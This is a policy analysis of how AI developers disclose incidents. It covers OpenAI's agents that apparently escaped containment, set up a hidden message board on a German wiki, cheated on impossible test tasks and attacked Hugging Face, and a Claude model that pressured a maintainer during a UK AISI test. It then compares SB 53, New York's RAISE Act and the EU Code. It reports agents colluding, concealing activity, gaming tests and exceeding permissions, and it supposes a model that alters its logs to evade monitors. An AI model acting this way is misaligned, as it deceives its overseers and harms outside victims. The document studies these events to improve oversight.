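The investigation's scope drew more criticism than the redactions. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford said that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thought METR had to consider its future access when deciding how hard to press OpenAI.

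METR partly agrees with Krueger. It acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Cotra, who helped make those decisions, later judged the report to be close to her standard for public evidence.

Several OpenAI researchers told METR in conversation that the models had generally tended, since at least May, to set up unauthorised message boards of various kinds. METR's transcripts for July could not have shown this. METR reported it in a footnote, which appeared nine days before the public heard about the German website.

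### The German website and Senator Blumenthal's questions

On 4 September Reuters published Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. It reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a publicly editable German site for programmers. The agents used the site to share ways of cheating on tasks and hiding their activity. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale had found the activity while searching the internet for stray agents. About half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI.

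The activity began on 24 May, according to the software developer Simon Willison, and a moderator started clearing it up on 2 June. It surged on 16 June and dropped to zero on 22 June, then resumed for a last burst in early July. Nolan writes that it stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down. If the researchers were right, somebody at OpenAI knew about the agents before the attack on Hugging Face.

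Seetharaman and Satter's two sources gave a later date. They said OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks before the article and kept it quiet while they dealt with the July incident. Both accounts could be true, since some staff may have known in June and senior officials only in August. Four people also said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted a wider inquiry and had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation.

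OpenAI gave two main explanations for its silence. One, which its spokesperson gave to Reuters, was that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident. OpenAI's technical report does describe other events from late May that took place in what it calls an "unrelated research workload", but those events involved Hugging Face's website, so OpenAI may have applied a consistent rule. The rule was still convenient for OpenAI, because readers of the August report mostly wanted to know whether agents had done this sort of thing elsewhere.

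The day after the Reuters story, OpenAI confirmed the episode in a statement that Satter quotes, and argued that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that developers did not intend. The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI had no deadline to meet, but not why it waited for a news report, since it could have disclosed the episode voluntarily. OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about what it had known and why it had waited.

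The usual security reasons for secrecy don't fit the website well. The agents had stopped and anyone could read their messages, so OpenAI had little to hide from attackers or rivals. It might have needed time to confirm that the agents were its own. But on 3 September, the day before the story appeared, OpenAI launched a new model, Astra, which it acknowledged was harder to monitor. People deciding how much to worry about Astra would have wanted to know that earlier agents had worked together on a public website for about a month.

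Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Sam Altman on 9 September with seven sets of questions and asked for answers by 24 September. He wanted:

- a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment and did something unauthorised;
- a list of the websites and other channels the agents had used, and an explanation of how OpenAI failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages;
- an account of any limits on what METR and Redwood could see;
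- the steps OpenAI had taken to assess whether Astra's design would make oversight harder;
- the reason it released Astra despite that risk;
- the date it learned that agents might have used other sites, and the reason it did not disclose this;
- the date its Safety and Security Committee heard about the breaches, and any of the committee's recommendations that OpenAI had rejected or not carried out.

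Part of the answer on METR was already public. OpenAI had set a period of 18 days for the data, though nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed came from the last seven. Blumenthal had repeated a press report that OpenAI allowed data from only one week. The 18-day period excluded nearly all the activity on the German website, and METR's seven questions did not cover the rest of that activity.

The question about the committee may be the most useful of the seven, because OpenAI could have told its own overseers everything in confidence on the day it found out, without helping an attacker or a rival. Security would therefore be a much weaker excuse for telling them late than for telling the public late.

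OpenAI's most substantial public response was a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment, which it had promised in its statement on the website. It published the framework a week after Blumenthal's letter, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six cases from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that OpenAI was also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally. That process may matter more than the framework, since the warnings in May and June never reached the right people.

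By then volunteers were doing some of the disclosure. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), they had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were small. Nobody had linked most of them to a particular company, and identifying whose agents they were would require the developers' records.

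Pressure also came from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, who opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. He called it reckless to keep testing after staff had detected the agents' behaviour.

### OpenAI's 2023 breach and the UK institute's test

OpenAI did not publicly disclose a more ordinary break-in three years earlier. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The public learned of this in July 2024, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI had told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public, because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners. OpenAI also hadn't told the FBI, the newspaper reported,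 because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

OpenAI had a better case for staying silent about the 2023 breach than about the website. No outside victim needed a warning, and publicity might have attracted other hackers. But these reasons don't justify keeping the news from the FBI, which could have investigated without publicity and was better placed to judge who the hacker was. Other AI companies, if told, might also have checked their own messaging systems. OpenAI seems to have considered only whether the breach had harmed its customers and partners, not who else could have learned from it.

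In July 2026, during a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. By late August, it had published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its cyber tests. In October, it published an analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic published its own analysis the same month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

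The later analysis contained information that an early notice could not have. The institute replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When the institute asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Experiments like these take weeks, so they are a good reason to publish a second report but don't justify delaying the first.

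In the British case, one organisation built the model and another tested it. Each knew the other might publish, so neither could easily have kept the matter quiet or given a flattering account. OpenAI built the models, ran the tests and held nearly all the records, so it controlled what outsiders could learn until Hugging Face and the website's readers found their own evidence.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

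The best security reason to delay disclosure is that a flaw hasn't been fixed. OpenAI's agents had found previously unknown flaws in JFrog's software, which other companies also use. An announcement with technical details would have exposed all of those companies to attack before JFrog could fix the flaws. Stolen passwords that still work are also a reason to delay. These reasons end when the supplier publishes a fix or the victim changes the passwords, respectively.

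Investigators also like to work quietly so that an intruder doesn't learn what they know and destroy evidence. This argument is much weaker when the intruder is the company's own model, because the company can switch it off. Within days, OpenAI shut down the family of models involved. After that, the main benefit of waiting to disclose was accuracy, which matters, as Hugging Face's corrections show. But a company can publish what it is sure of and mark the rest as unknown.

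Other victims may want disclosure delayed. A small company, for example, might need to warn its customers before reporters start calling. But victims can also want prompt disclosure. Hugging Face went public before it knew who had attacked it, and its chief executive later called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A company should therefore ask the victim before delaying disclosure on the victim's behalf.

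The main safety reason to disclose quickly is that other developers may have the same problem. METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against their developers' wishes.

Some of the most useful information is also safe to disclose. OpenAI found that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. METR concluded that some tasks were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. Any developer running the same test was giving its own agents the same reason to cheat. A short warning in mid-July to remove those tasks, or to watch the agents that received them, would have revealed nothing about how to break into anyone's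 servers.

Security and safety conflict less over incidents than they seem to, because they mostly concern different information. The security team needs to keep the attack method secret until someone fixes the vulnerability. Other developers need to know how the agents behaved and what triggered that behavior. A company that treats the whole incident as one secret will withhold both kinds of information until the last vulnerability is fixed.

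### A separate deadline for each audience

A company could instead give each audience its own deadline and its own version of the facts. The following is one possible scheme, with the clock starting when any employee has good reason to suspect an incident:

| Audience | What the company tells them | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and the makers of flawed software | What happened to them, what to fix and which passwords to change | 24 hours |
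| The company's own safety committee | Everything known so far | 24 hours |
| Authorities | A short notice of what is known and unknown, with later updates | 3 days |
| Other frontier developers | How the agents behaved, what set them off and how to look for it, but no working attack | 7 days |
| The public | That the incident happened, how serious it was, and who was affected if they agree | 30 days |
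| The public | A full account, with an outside evaluator's findings | 90 days |

These times are illustrative, and the law sets some deadlines of its own. The short times assume that a first notice can be incomplete. The company could ask for an extension on a particular detail, such as an unpatched flaw, but not on the whole notice.

If the clock had started on 26 May 2026, other developers would have heard by 2 June and the public by 25 June, 16 days before agents entered Hugging Face. The notice would have helped mostly by making OpenAI write down what its agents were doing, so that the committee and senior managers had to read about it before the July tests. It might not have helped Hugging Face directly, since nobody knew it would become a target. For the German website, if the clock had started on 22 June, the public would have heard by 22 July, more than six weeks before Reuters reported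 the story.

If the disclosure clock had started only on 5 July, when OpenAI found the damage to its own system, other developers would have heard by 12 July. By then the agents were already inside Hugging Face. The starting point therefore matters more than the length of any deadline. A rule that starts the clock when senior managers "become aware", which a company may prefer, rewards managers for not finding out. Starting it when any employee has good reason for suspicion removes that incentive but causes more false alarms.

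False alarms and minor cases could easily overwhelm the scheme. Agents misbehave in small ways all the time, and after the July incident OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models' work. Companies need a threshold for reporting because there would otherwise be too many reports to read, but whoever applies the threshold can decide that an awkward case falls below it. OpenAI called the German website an instance of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed, which made a separate announcement seem unnecessary. Written rules about which cases to report would leave less room for such decisions. For example, a company could be required to report any case in which an agent changes an outside system without permission.

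The notice to other developers is the most likely to leak. It goes to competitors, who would learn something about an unreleased model, and the more companies receive it, the sooner a reporter or an attacker will see it. It is also unclear which developers should receive it. Leaving out foreign developers would protect secrets, but a dangerous failure at a foreign company could harm everyone. A neutral body could collect the reports and pass them on without naming the source, although there are so few frontier developers that the others could often guess which one it was.

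Some incidents have no fix to wait for, since further training may only hide a model's tendency to cheat or to conspire with other agents. The company should usually meet the 90-day disclosure deadline anyway, because customers can limit what their agents can access. But it could leave out the prompts or conditions that reliably produce the behaviour.

Deadlines also do little when a company decides to stay silent, because outsiders can't tell that it has missed one. Volunteers found the German website only because the agents had written in public, under names that pointed to OpenAI. If the agents had used a private server, the incident might never have become public. An embedded evaluator could compare a company's internal incident log with what it has reported, but only if the log is within the scope the company agreed to.

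## What the law makes developers report and lets them withhold

In the cases so far, companies mostly decided what to disclose. Three sets of rules now govern some of those decisions: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under each, developers disclose more to a public authority than to the public.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

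California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026 (Governor of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The idea behind the law comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes that idea as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and publish evidence for them, while giving public bodies the power to check. The law covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

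New York's law uses the same thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a similar law.

Developers must comply with the EU's AI Act, and they can show that they do by signing the voluntary Code or in some other way. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission could start enforcing them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused.

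No federal law overrides the state AI laws yet. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can lead to lawsuits but can't repeal a state law. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them but would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The White House Accord is voluntary and doesn't override state laws. After the November midterms, Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) expected the patchwork of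 state laws to continue, though a federal standard had become possible.

California may go further. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on checking AI systems. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors. His administration's November proposals, which are not law, would require independent testing, widen incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

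### The rules side by side

The table uses the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the rewritten act in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). It takes the Code's incident deadlines from a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code |
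|---|---|---|---|
| What the company publishes | A safety framework; a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part | The same, with the framework described "in detail" | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where others need them to assess or reduce risk |
| What only an authority gets | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same | A full report on each model before release, including test results; incident reports |
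| Incidents that count | Four kinds, explained below | The same four | Serious harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days by severity, updates every 4 weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution |
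| Grounds for redacting what it publishes | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information |
| Must it explain redactions? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The same | No explicit duty |
| Must it keep the originals? | For 5 years | For 5 years | The authority gets the full report, and the company keeps its documentation for 10 years |
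| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff who report to certain people | None in the act | The Code discourages retaliation, and EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Both states' definitions of an incident depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. That incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control.

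A company must then report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gets at the model weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

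AI security teams most fear a foreign intelligence service copying a frontier model's weights. Neither state law would require the company to report this if nobody got hurt, though SB 53's own whistleblower section uses a wider definition that includes thefts that only damage property. The EU's Code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident even if it injures nobody, and specifically mentions the theft of weights.

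The states allow redactions for two of the three reasons for secrecy. Companies can withhold information from attackers on grounds of cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and from competitors on grounds of trade secrets. Avoiding embarrassment, the third reason, is not a permitted ground. A company must describe what kind of information it redacted and why. This resembles an evaluator's right to describe limits, except that the company writes the description itself. The company must keep the original for five years, so a lawsuit could expose a false description. But nobody has to check the redactions beforehand, and a company can call many things trade secrets.

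These redaction rules apply only to documents a developer publishes to comply with the law. They don't cover an outside evaluator's report, so Anthropic's redactions of METR's November report depended on the contract between the two.

Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. So a company may often stay silent about an incident but may not deny it. It's less clear how this rule applies to accurate but unhelpful statements, such as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2".

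### Evaluators' rights under the EU's Code

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but don't require it to give any of them access. The laws do remove one possible deterrent to giving access. Providing a model to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so the developer doesn't have to publish a report when it does so.

The EU's Code goes much further. After a release, a signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chains of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing them. It may not train on their tests without permission, and it may not retaliate against them legally or technically, for example by suing them or closing their accounts. In return, evaluators must avoid disrupting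 the service, misusing personal data, endangering the public or using their findings to make threats.

Evaluators must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but that procedure can't normally delay publication more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. This is about six weeks, close to the 45 days CERT traditionally allows for software flaws. The company can take longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the danger.

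The same Code requires signatories to protect their models against theft, including by insiders. It reduces the conflict by letting companies choose how to provide access, such as through a remote interface, at their premises or on their own hardware. They can also set stricter security rules for the version with the fewest safeguards. The security duty doesn't apply to any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief could download the better model instead.

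The main gap is that these access rights begin only after release, when the worst cases METR describes may already have happened. For unreleased models, evaluators must rely on the Code's vaguer commitment to "appropriate" access.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, gets much more information. Before release, it receives the company's reasons for accepting the model's risks, all the relevant test results, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It can ask for more samples. Because the samples are random, the company can't pick the most flattering ones. The company must also describe what access it gave outside evaluators, or have the evaluators tell the Office directly.

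### Who counts as a whistleblower

SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. They can report the problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or fix it. A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who files one, and share the reports every quarter with its directors, except for any director accused in the report.

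In court, an employee only has to show that their report probably contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished them even without the report. When deciding whether to halt the punishment during the case, a judge must consider whether the punishment would discourage other staff from speaking up.

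The list of people to whom an employee can make a protected report leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. What Tomek Korbak told METR as OpenAI's technical contact would therefore not have been protected, however serious the danger. Leaving out evaluators is defensible because they have no legal duty to keep a report safe or act on it. But now that evaluators work inside companies, staff will often find it most natural to raise a concern with them. California could add evaluators that the company has already invited in and that have signed a confidentiality agreement.

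New York's act has no whistleblower protection of its own but leaves existing employment law in place. The EU's general whistleblower law covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, and in some circumstances protects those who go to the press after an authority fails to act.

### One escaped model and three deadlines

Suppose that on the morning of Monday, 1 February 2027, a large developer confirms that an unreleased model has left its test environment. The model used an unknown flaw in a supplier's software, entered the servers of two other companies and copied some files. It also altered its own logs to hide this from the developer's monitors. Nobody is hurt and the weights are safe, but the supplier needs three weeks to fix the flaw. The developer works in both states and has signed the EU's Code.

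In California and New York, the incident probably counts as reportable because the model altered the logs, which is deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. Both laws also list an uncontrolled cyberattack as one way a catastrophe could happen. But the company still has to judge whether the incident shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and it could argue that two minor break-ins do not.

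| Latest time | Who must hear | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 4 February | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Saturday, 6 February | The EU's AI Office | The Code's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Tuesday, 16 February | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| 1 January 2028 | State officials and legislators in California and New York | Annual reports with anonymous totals |

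The developer might argue that the EU deadline doesn't apply to an unreleased model, because the AI Act mostly regulates models that a company puts on the European market.

All the individual reports are due before the supplier fixes the flaw. In the two states this creates little danger, because the report needs only the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The company can leave out how the attack worked. The EU's Code calls for the chain of events, the affected parties and an analysis of the cause. Both officials and anyone who steals the report can learn much more from it.

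The table does not include the supplier or the two victims. None of the three sets of rules requires the developer to tell them, though other laws might, for instance if the files held personal data. The state authorities may forward an incident report to other parts of government, but neither law expressly lets them send it to a victim or another developer. The people who could close the hole therefore depend on the company choosing to tell them, or on an official finding another way to warn them.

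The public would learn very little. Incident reports are exempt from both states' public records laws, and the annual reports appear eleven months later without naming the company. If the model goes on sale, the company's published risk summary might mention the episode. The exemption also covers real incidents. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, but nobody can find out through a public records request whether OpenAI filed a report.

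Neither state would require a report if the model had broken into the same servers without deceiving its developer, or if the deception had occurred in a test designed to provoke it. The 24-hour rule has a similar gap because it applies only to what already counts as a critical safety incident. If the model entered a hospital's systems openly and put patients in danger, the company would apparently have no duty to report under either act until somebody was hurt.

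The deadlines also start differently. California's 15 days run from when the company discovers the incident, so if staff ignore an alert, the deadline may not have started. New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which makes it harder to gain time by delaying a final decision on whether one did.

### Why a confidential report is a compromise

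The danger from attackers and competitors is a much weaker reason to withhold information from officials than from the public. Officials can also do things that an evaluator can't, such as sue, and the company can't end their involvement. California's legislature justified keeping the reports from everyone else by finding that publishing them could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

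Reporting helps only if the authority understands what it receives. California chose an agency best known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, and New York chose its regulator of banks and insurers. Neither is obviously equipped to judge whether a model's deception shows increased catastrophic risk. Short reports make that judgment harder, because even an expert would need logs to tell a minor fault from a warning sign. Ziosi writes that California will have to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

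This problem looks fixable, mostly with money and hiring. New York can charge large developers for the cost of running its new office. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. The verification organisations that California plans to certify could also advise the state.

The authority's own security is harder to guarantee. A single office that collects every developer's incident reports is an attractive target, and governments do lose such data. In January 2024 hackers broke into an online tool that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, used to collect security information from chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that data was stolen, but warned the plants that it might have been. SB 53 applies the need-to-know rule to reports on internal use. The authority could also accept a brief first notice and inspect the technical details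 on the company's premises, so that it holds less data that could be stolen.

The objection that the authority may never inform the public is the most serious because the law in both states creates the problem. Officials may send a report to other parts of government, but they don't have to publish it, even years after the supplier has fixed the flaw. California's officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before they pass a report on, while New York's may do so but don't have to. There are so few frontier developers that an anonymous total detailed enough to be useful could identify the company, so a cautious agency would probably keep it vague.

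A legislature could keep the confidential report but require the authority to publish a short account, or explain publicly why it can't, within a set period, say 90 days after the fix. This would weaken security very little, and it would give the authority a reason to read the reports carefully, since people could later see how it had responded.

Penalties may be too small to change a company's behaviour. The maximum fine under California's act is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the act counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no fine under the act if they don't.

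### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

The state laws have no channel for warning other developers, so the companies need their own. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member companies, which then included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In the invented incident, the developer could use this agreement to tell the other members how its model got out and what to look for.

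Companies have reason to share less about a new model than about a common attacker, because the warnings go to direct competitors. The agreement also doesn't help developers outside the Forum, and outsiders can't easily tell how often members use it.

### Legal protection for people who find flaws

Most outside researchers have no contract with a developer. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a public model may have broken the terms of use to find it, and risks a closed account or a lawsuit for reporting it. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed to treat AI flaws more like software flaws, with three changes:

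- researchers would use a standard form for reports and follow agreed rules of conduct;
- developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, including harmful behaviour as well as security holes, and would promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules, a promise known as a safe harbour;
- a central body would pass each report to every company whose models might share the flaw.

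The proposed safe harbour also helps security, because it gives a researcher who fears a lawsuit a reason to tell the company about a flaw first. Without it, the researcher may stay silent, leaving the flaw for an attacker to find, or may publish it anonymously without warning the company. The developer's main worry is that an attacker could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues' rules of conduct are meant to distinguish researchers from attackers, and the safe harbour wouldn't protect anyone who broke them. A company's promise of safe harbour also doesn't bind a prosecutor or another company whose systems the researcher touched.

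The central body is the most original part, but it would hold working attacks on many companies' models at once, as would a government office that stores incident reports. It could reduce the risk by forwarding each report quickly and deleting its own copy of the details.

Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for reporting some methods of bypassing their safeguards, usually in narrow programs. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for other companies, published standard safe-harbour terms for AI research that its customers can adopt. The EU's Code has the strongest version, which bans retaliation and limits delays, but it protects only evaluators a company has selected. The central body seems furthest from adoption, so a researcher who finds a flaw in five companies' models still has to contact all five and hope each one welcomes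 the report.

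## How AI companies split or merge safety and security

These laws mostly let developers choose how to organise their safety and security staff. That choice affects how a company settles disagreements between the two groups, often before any regulator or outside evaluator hears of them.

Suppose a safety researcher wants to test whether an unreleased model behaves worse when it detects no monitoring. She asks to run it for two weeks on separate machines with the usual monitoring switched off, but the company's security rules forbid unmonitored use of unreleased models.

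Some companies have separate safety and security teams that meet only at a senior committee. Neither team can overrule the other, so when a security rule blocks a safety test, the rule stands until the committee decides. If the committee meets once a month, the company may release the model before then. The likely error is that a useful test is never run, even though nobody refused it. Each team may also see only its own part of an incident. The advantage is that senior people hear both arguments and the disagreement is recorded.

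If one team or executive is responsible for both safety and security, the decision could take an afternoon. The executive can also compromise, for example by allowing the test on fewer machines. But an executive with a security background may refuse too often, and one with a research background may approve too easily. Because the argument happens inside one office, the company can repeat the same kind of mistake without anyone noticing.

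A company can also spread safety and security duties across its research and product groups. The manager who trains or ships the model then usually makes the decisions about both. This manager knows the model best but also has a launch date to meet, so the group might skip a two-week safety test and put off a security fix. Risks that cross several groups may have no owner.

### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to May 2026

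OpenAI has used parts of all three arrangements in three years. In December 2023 it set up a Preparedness team to track and forecast catastrophic risks, and a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company (OpenAI, 2023). Under the later version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends what safeguards a model needs to be safe and secure. The company's leaders, who also run the business, make the final decision to approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision.

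OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman as its leader, weeks after he dismantled an earlier safety team, according to Morris (2024) in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. That September, OpenAI made it an independent board committee with the power to delay launches, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company's business.

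Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised the restructuring, reviewed how this was working in September. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its questions had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. But the committee's members are all part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board.

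The committee can evidently stop a launch, but it is much less suited to disputes that come up every week, such as the researcher's request. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders can't tell which disputes would reach the committee.

In 2025, OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, whose job was to stop model weights and other secrets from leaving the company. Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, relays The Information's report and OpenAI's explanation that it had to adapt to a wider set of threats as it grew. OpenAI may have replaced the staff with people who had different skills, so the cuts don't prove that its protection got weaker. But insider-risk specialists are best placed to tell a leak from a legitimate conversation with an evaluator. A company with fewer of them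 may rely more on blanket rules and automatic alerts, which would make work like Tomek Korbak's riskier.

In March 2026 OpenAI assigned safety to Mark Chen, its head of research, and security to Greg Brockman, its president, according to *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, an anonymous Intelligibberish commentary that cites The Information. Any dispute they couldn't settle would presumably have gone to Altman, who was focused on data centres.

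In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* described separate heads for safety systems, preparedness and information security. It also described separate incident response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity, but didn't explain which applies when an incident involves both. The attack on Hugging Face two months later involved both. The leaders who dealt with the damage to OpenAI's systems in July didn't know about the message board that other staff had noticed as early as May. Nothing public shows that the separate plans caused this, but separate teams tend to make this kind of mistake.

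### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Chen told staff that safety should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again. Its head of safety is leaving*. The newsletter essay *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report* quotes another reason he gave, that OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and had less time between releases.

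Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. Both sides have a point. People who work alongside the training team can get a dangerous method changed before anyone uses it, while people outside it are in a better position to stop the finished model. A company could have both, but only if the outside reviewers don't report to the person whose model they are reviewing.

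In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman said that more capable technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the change would integrate research, safety, security and model development more closely. The company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, also called the change streamlining.

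On 18 August OpenAI denied having disbanded the team. A spokesperson told TNW that the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) carries the denial above its original article and notes that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

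Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate dangers, and they disagree mostly about whether this arrangement is still a team. If all the leaders report to the head of safety, OpenAI has spread the work less widely than the first reports suggested. Dylan Scandinaro stopped leading the team after about five months and moved to studying AI that improves itself.

Jan Leike, who co-led an earlier OpenAI safety team and resigned in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products". TNW sets out a defence of OpenAI, which is that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, while specialists who sit with the engineers can get problems fixed. In early August, OpenAI slowed development of its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached the company's "critical" threshold.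 So someone could still hold back a model, although OpenAI hasn't said who made that decision.

Dividing the work by subject seems riskiest for incidents like the one in July. The agents were skilled at hacking, they were cheating on a test, and the barriers meant to contain them had failed. A cybersecurity specialist would mostly notice the skill, while an alignment specialist would mostly notice the cheating. Someone needs to connect these observations, and under the arrangement OpenAI describes, that person is apparently Jain.

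### OpenAI's review process in November

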